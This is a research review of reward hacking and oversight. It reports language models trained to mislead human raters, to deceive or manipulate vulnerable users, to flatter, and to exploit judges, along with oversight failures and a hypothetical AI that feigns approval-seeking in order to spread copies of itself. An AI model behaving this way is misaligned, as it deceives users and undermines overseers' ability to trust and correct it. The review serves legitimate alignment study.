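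Penalizing a policy's KL divergence from the starting model works against light-tailed evaluator errors but fails against heavy-tailed ones. Suppose a policy raises its average score by about 1 by producing, one time in 1,000, an output that the evaluator overrates by 1,000. If the error is light-tailed, with a chance $e^{-t}$ of exceeding $t$, this requires a KL divergence of about 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies score arbitrarily high while barely differing from the starting model and being no more helpful. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of helpfulness, and helpfulness has no upper limit, loosening the penalty enough makes the policy with the highest penalized score arbitrarily helpful.

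They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of sampled text looked roughly normal for both. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03, which is too small a gain to justify the divergence. This is reassuring about those two models. But the independence assumption seems false in practice, as they acknowledge, and their theorems show that bad policies exist without showing that training would reach them. A test suite that scores outputs 0 or 1 can't have this problem, since none of its errors can be enormous. For reward models with unbounded scores, reducing the average error could make matters worse if the rare errors grow.

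### Raters who miss more and users who can be played

In all these experiments a program defined the truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write short programs. They trained the question-answering model against one of two reward models, one built from human judgments of similar arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two answers. The programming model earned a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which imitates how their raters checked code.

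For 250 sampled questions per task, raters then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which model wrote them. They had 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. The answers were hardly more accurate after training, but raters approved more of them.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
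|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong. On programming, raters put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's outputs, spending longer on them and writing more tests. But its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote, including tests not used in training. On the passage questions, the trained model fabricated evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. Raters also accepted more of its wrong answers to these questions with complete confidence, while on programming the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues call the confidence results preliminary,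 and their bonus scheme discouraged raters from admitting they were unsure.

With a better evaluator that rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the damage. Rewarding correctness was possible only because the tasks came with answer keys, which most work lacks.

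The experiment also shows why developers may not notice the problem. They usually check a trained model by having people look at its outputs, and that check became less reliable. Other researchers had used an automatic detector called a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to pick out deliberately planted flaws in another model's code almost perfectly, but it was little better than guessing on these programs. The models were small and the raters short of time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to expert review.

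A model usually knows nothing about a paid rater and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, but users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's safety-trained chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users played by another language model. In one setting, users discuss problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist, and some reward it for encouraging the habit.

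When all the users were like this, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users exploitable. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The descriptions originally hinted that these users were gullible, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed the hint. Under the detection arithmetic, training favors this behavior when a policy can tell where the evaluator is weak. Here it appeared in a model of modest size that explored only by random sampling.

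In one experiment, researchers used user ratings to train an assistant on a booking task in which the booking software fails and the user can't see this. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at the destination. This filtering reduced harmful behavior in several settings, but here it led to a tactic that is harder to spot. In a therapy setting, the filter recognized most of the bad conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got through.

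Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on standard safety benchmarks, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the added data had fixed the problem. Even without the added data, tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in models trained entirely on exploitable users, and they showed no difference when 2% of users were exploitable.

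When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning. The model may have learned a justification along with the rewarded behavior, but written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer, so the finding doesn't establish the model's goal. The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, some unrealistically, but its conclusions require only that a small minority of real users reward bad behavior, which is plausible.

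### Agreement with the user

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, after the model became excessively flattering, to the point of being unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that OpenAI has attributed lapses in its models' behavior to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in training. That explanation fits the experiments with simulated users, since a rating given at the end of a pleasant conversation can't reflect what happens later. But this is a company's diagnosis of its own product, without a controlled comparison to isolate the cause.

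Shapira and colleagues work out when preference training should make a model more sycophantic, by which they mean more likely to endorse a user's false belief. They start from the best possible policy under a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let $p$ be the starting model's probability of endorsing the belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its correcting answers, where $\beta$ is again the penalty strength. Training changes the probability of agreeing by

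$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. With a strong penalty, this is essentially when agreeing answers score higher on average. With a weak penalty, a few very high scores can make agreement more common even if its average score is lower. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 10, so corrections score higher on average. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, training with $\beta = 10$ lowers this slightly, to 19.5%, but training with $\beta = 1$ raises it to 97%. An evaluator that scores corrections higher on average can thus still train a model to flatter if the penalty is weak enough. As with lying in the blind spot, a model that almost never agrees initially changes little unless $m_1$ is much larger than $m_0$.

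Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-$n$ sampling made a model more sycophantic as $n$ grew, and on the others it made the model less so. Full reinforcement learning produced a more sycophantic model overall, even though correcting answers scored higher on most prompts.

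Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's lean toward agreement to the people who compare the answers, and show that knowing which answers raters usually prefer isn't enough to predict it. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and only 1% of the time in the tenth, they prefer agreement in most pairs, but the average log-odds, which the reward model learns from, is slightly against it. They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt.

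They propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ when that is positive, or 4.9 points in the example with $\beta = 1$. At best, the remedy leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before training. They didn't test it, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$ sampling. The penalty requires detecting agreement, which can be implicit or conveyed by what an answer omits. They warn that optimizing against a noisy detector risks exploiting its errors, so training could end up rewarding answers that fool the detector.

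That starting level may be considerable. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models, from those trained only to predict text to the released assistants, by measuring the probability each gave to the answers on multiple-choice questions. Although no evaluator had scored the text-prediction models, every one of them gave a wrong answer more probability when someone in the prompt suggested it, and the increase was larger when that person was a professor than when they were an unreliable stranger.

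By contrast, the text-prediction models mostly kept a correct answer when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The released assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. This change was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers before preference training. Preference training then reduced the habit of giving way in the Tülu-3 family, but in OLMo-2 the habit grew at every stage. So a sycophantic assistant isn't by itself proof that an evaluator selected for sycophancy. Preference training can amplify or reduce the habit depending on the recipe, which is consistent with the calculation by Shapira and colleagues.

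Yao and colleagues also found that a common test can miss sycophancy. The test counts how often a model changes its answer when the user suggests another, which happens only if the suggestion outweighs the model's preference for its original answer. Later training made that preference about 2 to 20 times stronger, so the assistants changed their answers less often in a single turn, even though the suggestions influenced them at least as much as before. Such a model would look less sycophantic on the test, but it would also be harder to talk out of a wrong answer. These results come mainly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answering with a single letter, and models that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

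## The reply that with a good enough evaluator, pleasing it and helping are the same

Much of the harm in these experiments came from a gap between what the evaluator approved of and what would have helped. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, their models misled people far less. If developers could close the gap entirely, a policy could please the evaluator only by helping, and training that selects for approval would be safe for users.

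Let $Y(x)$ be the set of outputs that the policy can reach in answer to a prompt $x$. The evaluator agrees exactly with helpfulness on that prompt if, for every pair $y$ and $y'$ in $Y(x)$,

$$R(x,y) > R(x,y') \iff H(x,y) > H(x,y')$$

If the evaluator is good enough, the output with the highest score is also the most helpful, and no output the model can reach scores higher than its helpfulness warrants. This follows from the definitions.

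Scores that match the order of helpfulness are enough if the policy can choose its best output for each prompt separately, but not when training improves some tasks at the expense of others. In the earlier example, where lying and admitting failure both scored 0, an assistant that repaired more programs and lied about the rest outscored a more helpful, honest one. It would still do so if admissions scored 0.01, even though the scores would then match the order of helpfulness exactly. To rule this out, the size of the score differences has to match too, for instance when $R(x,y) = a\,H(x,y) + c(x)$ with the same positive $a$ for every prompt.

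An evaluator whose errors are all small does little harm. If $R$ and $H$ use the same scale and never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on a reachable output, the top-scoring output is at most $2\varepsilon$ less helpful than the most helpful one, because the evaluator can overrate the top-scoring output by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the most helpful one by at most $\varepsilon$. But this bound depends on the largest error, and an evaluator that is accurate on average can still make a very large error on a rare output.

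### What the evaluator would need

For pleasing the evaluator and helping to be the same, the evaluator would have to know everything the policy knows that bears on helpfulness. If the assistant knows that it never started the program, and the evaluator sees only the report, the scores won't match actual helpfulness however carefully the evaluator reads. The evaluator would also have to keep up with the policy, because $Y(x)$ grows as the policy improves, and scores that were right for clumsy outputs may be wrong for clever ones. Finally, it would have to have no blind spots that the policy can recognize, since lying would raise the policy's score there however well the evaluator did elsewhere.

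Shah's answer to Byrnes sets a lower standard, under which the evaluator can make mistakes as long as the policy can't systematically exploit them. But whether an evaluator meets this standard also depends on the policy. If the policy learns to recognize more kinds of task, the same evaluator may no longer meet the standard.

### Helping the evaluator

*Scalable oversight* methods help an evaluator judge work it couldn't judge unaided. The simplest is to give a person an AI assistant to talk to. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable language model did substantially better on test questions than either the model or the people did alone.

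*Amplification*, an idea of Paul Christiano's, repeats that step. Christiano is an AI alignment researcher who also helped develop RLHF.

1. A person takes a question that is too hard for them and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current assistant answer the smaller questions, and the person combines the answers.
3. Developers train a new assistant to match what the person and the copies produced together, or use the combined answers to score its work.
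4. The new assistant takes over from the old one, and the person can now handle harder questions.

For the broken program, one copy might list the places where the crash could start, a second might run the program, and a third might compare the log with the report. The person could then score the report without reading the code. This works only if questions can be divided into smaller ones that can be answered separately, and if errors in the small answers don't build up. Leike and colleagues' version, recursive reward modeling, trains reward models instead. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as a process in which more capable reward models help train more powerful systems at each step.

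Developers can also train a model to write critiques for the evaluator. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Saunders and by McAleese and their colleagues, which found that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write outputs that are harder to criticize and are better critics themselves. So as models grow, judging gets harder but the available help improves, and it isn't obvious which changes faster. The critic may not need to be as capable as the model it criticizes. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from weaker models improved the answers of stronger ones, and that poor critiques reduced the benefit.

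### Debate and the argument nobody can check

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue about an answer in front of an evaluator, called the judge. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model submits a large change to a codebase, and another says that a function will return the wrong value on a particular input. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. A person who could never have reviewed the whole change can settle the dispute by looking up the version number.

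Debate works only if the honest debater can locate the flaw. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but not what its factors are. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one claim is false, but finding it means factoring the number, which may be practically impossible. The honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but loses anyway. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in early experiments on debate.

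Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to have the honest debater estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. The two players are a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob.

1. Alice gives a yes-or-no answer, and Bob states a probability for it. Alice earns more if Bob's probability favors her answer.
2. Alice splits the claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
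3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the larger claim was too high, too low or about right. She gains points if his probabilities for the smaller claims bear her out, and loses points if they point the other way.
4. Alice picks one smaller claim, and the process repeats on it for higher stakes.
5. Once the claims are small enough, a person judges one directly, and the last and largest reward compares Bob's probability with that verdict.

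Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Alice has split the prime-number claim into ten claims, each saying that a particular range contains no factor. Exactly one range does contain a factor, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

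Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest Alice can answer all the smaller claims and her argument is *stable*, she earns at least a fixed positive amount however Bob plays. In a stable argument, small errors in the parts have little effect on the conclusion. If each smaller claim changes its truth value with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some modest $\rho$. When two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has $\rho = 4$. They also prove that some Bob, using a bounded amount of extra computation, can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward close to what her share of correct answers would earn, even if her argument is obfuscated or unstable. The drawback is that Alice loses when her argument is true but unstable.

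It follows that if stable and answerable arguments almost always exist, Alice almost always gives the right answer in the game's equilibria. This is the nearest thing to a proof of the reply, since in equilibrium pleasing the judge and being correct coincide. The result assumes that the person judges small claims correctly, that the questions have checkable proofs, and that training reaches an equilibrium. The guaranteed reward can also be tiny. For $d$ levels of splitting it is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, or 1/4,096 with $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, which might be too small to affect a noisy training run. The bound on Bob's extra computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ claims per split, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability in a way that didn't work, an error that three of the authors found and corrected.

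### How well judges do with help

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments from before 2025, which gave mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from bringing evidence to the judge, which is one of the things that agreement requires.

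Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and several language models as judges. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated true and false statements about little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In a comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the judge questioned a single model that argued for one answer, right or wrong.

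| Judges | Help | Correct before | Correct after | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| People | Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| People in groups | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |

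Debate clearly moved people toward the truth, but 57.6% accuracy is still poor for training labels when guessing would have been right half the time. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, but a $p$-value of 1.0 is no evidence that it does. The language models were much more accurate to begin with, and debate moved them both toward and away from the truth. In panels of similar model judges, minority judges who had the right answer abandoned it more often than those who had the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. In diverse panels this pattern reversed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports, from a small sample, that human judges did better when they relied on physical or concrete evidence.

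Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weaker model judge. They used programming problems and logic puzzles with checkable answers, and let the critic agree or disagree with the proposed answer. For three of five pairs of models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally. It made no difference for the other two pairs.

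In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and once a critic had spoken, judges checked far less themselves and took its objection as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They found that one critique, with no rebuttals, gave most of the benefit. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This helps training, which reinforces overscored outputs such as accepted wrong answers.

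### Training against a judge with help

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how accurate it will be once a policy optimizes against it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems, using another language model as a judge that couldn't see the correct answers. With a judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the share of the smallest policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to almost 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, acceptance rose from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%. One wrong solution that the larger judge accepted was right until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

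A stronger judge was harder to fool, but the policy still found things to exploit. Wang also asked whether how quickly the policy fools the judge depends on the judge's lead over the policy or on the judge's own quality. In two comparisons he had specified in advance, the policy fooled the judge sooner where the judge's lead was larger. That fits the view that the judge's own quality matters more, but twelve combinations of policy and judge were too few to settle the question.

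The strongest evidence that helpfulness survives training comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the scores. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge scored it. In the debate version, the same policy also learned to act as a critic, and the judge read both the solution and the critique before voting eight times. If a fraction $r$ of the votes accepted the solution, the solver earned $r$ and the critic $1 - r$.

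In the baseline, rewards kept rising while the judge's verdicts became less accurate and the policy's own accuracy fell. Under debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the policy held its peak accuracy. Its peak on new problems was 74.7%, against 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The two-point improvement is small, but the stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Weakening the judge further let the policy exploit it sooner, but an extra round of debate compensated.

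These benefits depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer text and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training, and that limits on the players are needed to prevent it. A helper rewarded by the judge is under the same pressure as the model it is supposed to check. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest the results differed because the policy in the Wells experiment had little left to learn on its easier problems, which led Wells and colleagues to weaken it artificially.

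Developers can also update the evaluator. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained to resist adversarial inputs were harder to exploit. Policies trained with them stayed closer to the starting model, and a language model judge preferred their outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes schemes that alternate between updating the evaluator and the policy, so that the evaluator keeps up with the policy's current outputs. But it warns that the two may settle into a new and better-hidden form of exploitation.

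### Scoring after the consequences

The evaluators in these methods score an output before anyone has acted on it, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this is itself a source of error. A person who rates advice at the end of a conversation is predicting how it will turn out, and the assistant can make that prediction more optimistic without improving the outcome. In one example, a customer wants a screen with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. A model trained on immediate ratings says that two of them do.

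Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) shows the evaluator simulated consequences of the assistant's advice before the evaluator scores it. After the assistant gives its advice, a simulated customer decides whether to buy. Another language model then generates the consequence, for example that the screen lacks 8K resolution. The simulated consequences need not be perfectly accurate. Developers can keep the assistant's words out of the simulator's input, so the assistant gains nothing by talking up the product.

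When Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose as the advice got worse. They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate ratings and one trained differently, with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
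| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given right after the conversation could hardly distinguish a model that misled its customers from one that didn't. For the broken program, the evaluator would rate the report only after learning that the program crashed on its next start, so the false claim of success would lose its advantage.

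This closes the gap between how advice feels and how it turns out, but hindsight extends only as far as the simulation does. A program that loses data once a month would look fine in a simulation that ended as soon as the program started successfully. The scenarios were also simple, with one stated requirement and one purchase, and Liang and colleagues say longer chains of cause and effect would need more adaptive simulations.

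### An evaluator that grows with the agent

In 2022 Christiano wrote that he was most optimistic about training only on a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". Byrnes, who quotes this, isn't sure what Christiano had in mind, but guesses that AI assistants would help catch misbehavior. Christiano's essay *In defense of maximization* supports this guess. In it he considers the worry that an action chosen for maximum approval might be designed to be misunderstood. He replies that the overseer can enlist other AI systems of comparable power to point out misunderstandings, make the strongest objections, or argue for alternative actions. Slightly weaker systems can look for faults in the approval process beforehand, which matters most for faults that would compromise it irreversibly.

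Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how far such a process could go, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They set weaker language models to oversee stronger ones in four games and gave every model an Elo rating, the system chess players use. Between two players with the same scale, a deficit of 400 points means winning about one game in eleven. For a system 400 points stronger in general ability than its overseer, they estimated these chances of successful oversight, using the best number of intermediate overseers:

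| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The chances fell further for stronger systems. Debate did best because, on the main set of questions, stronger judges were more accurate but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. Part of its lead may come from the format, since a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time.

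The intermediate overseers resemble Shah's chain of trusted assistants. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage against an opponent of equal general ability, and the target is 400 points stronger. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Three steps succeed 82% of the time each, but only 56% together. Adding more steps lowers the overall chance further.

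These figures would be alarming for an AI that needs to escape only once. A training signal can tolerate more failures, since the evaluator that caught only a quarter of false reports still made honesty score best. So the scaling results don't refute Shah, but they leave open whether a much stronger policy would learn to predict the overseer's failures.

Byrnes's remaining objection is that the agent would still sometimes earn reward for breaking the rules unnoticed, which would shape what it comes to like. He compares it to a child who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and says he would love to go to outer space. Keeping the child off a rocket is trivially easy, but preventing him from sincerely wanting to go would mean following him around so that he never enjoyed being up high. Likewise, Byrnes says, developers may easily stop an AI from copying itself onto the internet and still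 fail to prevent it from wanting to.

This comparison is better than Byrnes's prisoner example, because the child develops the larger wish from small pleasures, as the AI is supposed to. But the child enjoys nearly every climb. Under the evaluator that catches a quarter of false reports, the AI is more like a child who enjoys three climbs and breaks an arm on the fourth. He might still love heights and only fear falling, as Byrnes would predict, or he might lose interest in climbing. Byrnes gives no experiment that would distinguish these outcomes.

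Supporters of growing evaluators have better evidence, but for a narrower claim. A critic kept a weaker judge useful through a long training run, and judging advice in hindsight removed the reward for rosy advice. In both cases the researchers could check results against the truth, and in the debate experiment they also had to stop the critic from exploiting the judge. One of Byrnes's readers had guessed that Christiano's plan would resemble generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other and one often wins outright. The critic did win outright when it was unrestricted. Kenton and colleagues' main comparison measures accuracy on new problems of the same kind, so it can't show how the policy would answer if it could detect that no critic would read the solution.

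## Why perfect agreement in training leaves the motive undetermined

Even if developers built an evaluator that gave the most helpful output the highest score in every training case, a model with a perfect record could have any of several motives.

Imagine three assistants working on the broken program. One wants to help the user, another wants approval, and the third wants to spread copies of itself to other computers. The third expects developers to replace it if it scores badly, so it seeks approval until it can copy itself. The scores are the same as in the earlier example.

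| Case | Wants to help | Wants approval | Wants to spread, and needs approval for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the repair works | Reports it, scores 1 | Reports it, scores 1 | Reports it, scores 1 |
| Training: the repair fails, and the evaluator starts the program | Admits it, scores 0 | Admits it, scores 0 | Admits it, scores 0 |
| After training: the repair fails, and the user can't start the program and will believe the report | Admits it | Claims success | Hides a copy of itself in the program |

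The three assistants give the same outputs, so they get the same scores. Because each assistant always gives the same report, its score always equals its own average. The term $R - b$ in the update formula is therefore zero, and training stops changing any of them. Their motives are *underdetermined*, meaning that the training data isn't enough to identify them, because several motives would have produced the same outputs.

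### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, exactly as the designers intended. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the network still ran the character skillfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

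An agent that ignores coins still reaches many of them. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that only made random rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Anyone who looked only at the success rate might have concluded that the agent was trying to get the coin and often failed.

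Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall, by letting it pass through. It ran on through the wall all 114 times it got there. Yet PPO's second network, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and these estimates did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. So two networks trained together on the same rewards had learned different proxies for the coin.

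In another game, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in levels where chests were twice as common as keys. When keys were instead twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. In training, keys had been only a means to a reward, as approval is for the assistant whose goal is to spread.

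Langosco and colleagues attribute these failures to two causes. The training levels didn't distinguish the intended goal from a simpler substitute, and the learning algorithm had an *inductive bias* toward the substitute, meaning it tended to prefer that solution over others that fit the data equally well.

Rohin Shah proposed the name *goal misgeneralization* for this. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues use it for cases where a model in a new setting can still do what its designers intended but behaves as though it had some other goal. Their definition requires only behavior that fits a goal, not an inner desire.

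One of their agents had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow a bot that knew the order. Paired with a bot that took a wrong order, it followed that bot too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its own past rewards throughout, so it had the information to change course if it had been seeking reward. Underdetermination therefore doesn't always lead to approval-seeking, since training may instill a motive that is neither the intended one nor a desire for reward.

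Their language-model example involved no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown quantities. Gopher learned to ask the user for the unknowns. When asked to add 6 and 2, it replied "What's 6?"

Another case shows how hard it can be to tell this failure from an evaluator's mistake. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Perhaps its training questions were mostly innocent, and it learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the raters may have preferred such answers. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

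*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* says that many of its examples were designed to fail, so they show that goal misgeneralization happens but not how often. It also describes a hypothetical coding model that wants people to click the "merge" button on its work. For a long time the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Later the model finds that it can steal money and bribe people to click.

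### Why more varied training can't settle every case

The coin problem is easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues' agent went after the coin much more often when only 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. Those levels favor an agent whose goal is the coin, because an agent that runs right loses reward whenever the coin is somewhere else.

Wanting to help and wanting approval lead to different outputs only where the most helpful output isn't the one the evaluator would approve of. In those cases the score, by definition, favors wanting approval, so adding them to training would push the model further toward that motive.

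Training on a scored case can discourage wanting approval only if the assistant misjudges the evaluator. For example, the assistant might lie because it wrongly believes that nobody will run the program, and training would then penalize the lie. But it could respond by learning to predict the evaluator better while keeping its motive, like Byrnes's scone buyer.

### Two ways to answer a question

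*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines the same problem for an AI that knows more than its evaluators. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and controls the vault's doors, sensors and alarms.

1. A predictor takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. A search picks the actions whose predicted footage people like best.
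3. Some actions produce good footage by tampering with the camera while a thief takes the diamond.
4. Developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

The developers hope to get a reporter that puts what the predictor has worked out into ordinary language, which Christiano and colleagues call the *direct translator*. They might instead get the *human simulator*, which answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. On the training questions the person's belief is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same error. When the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

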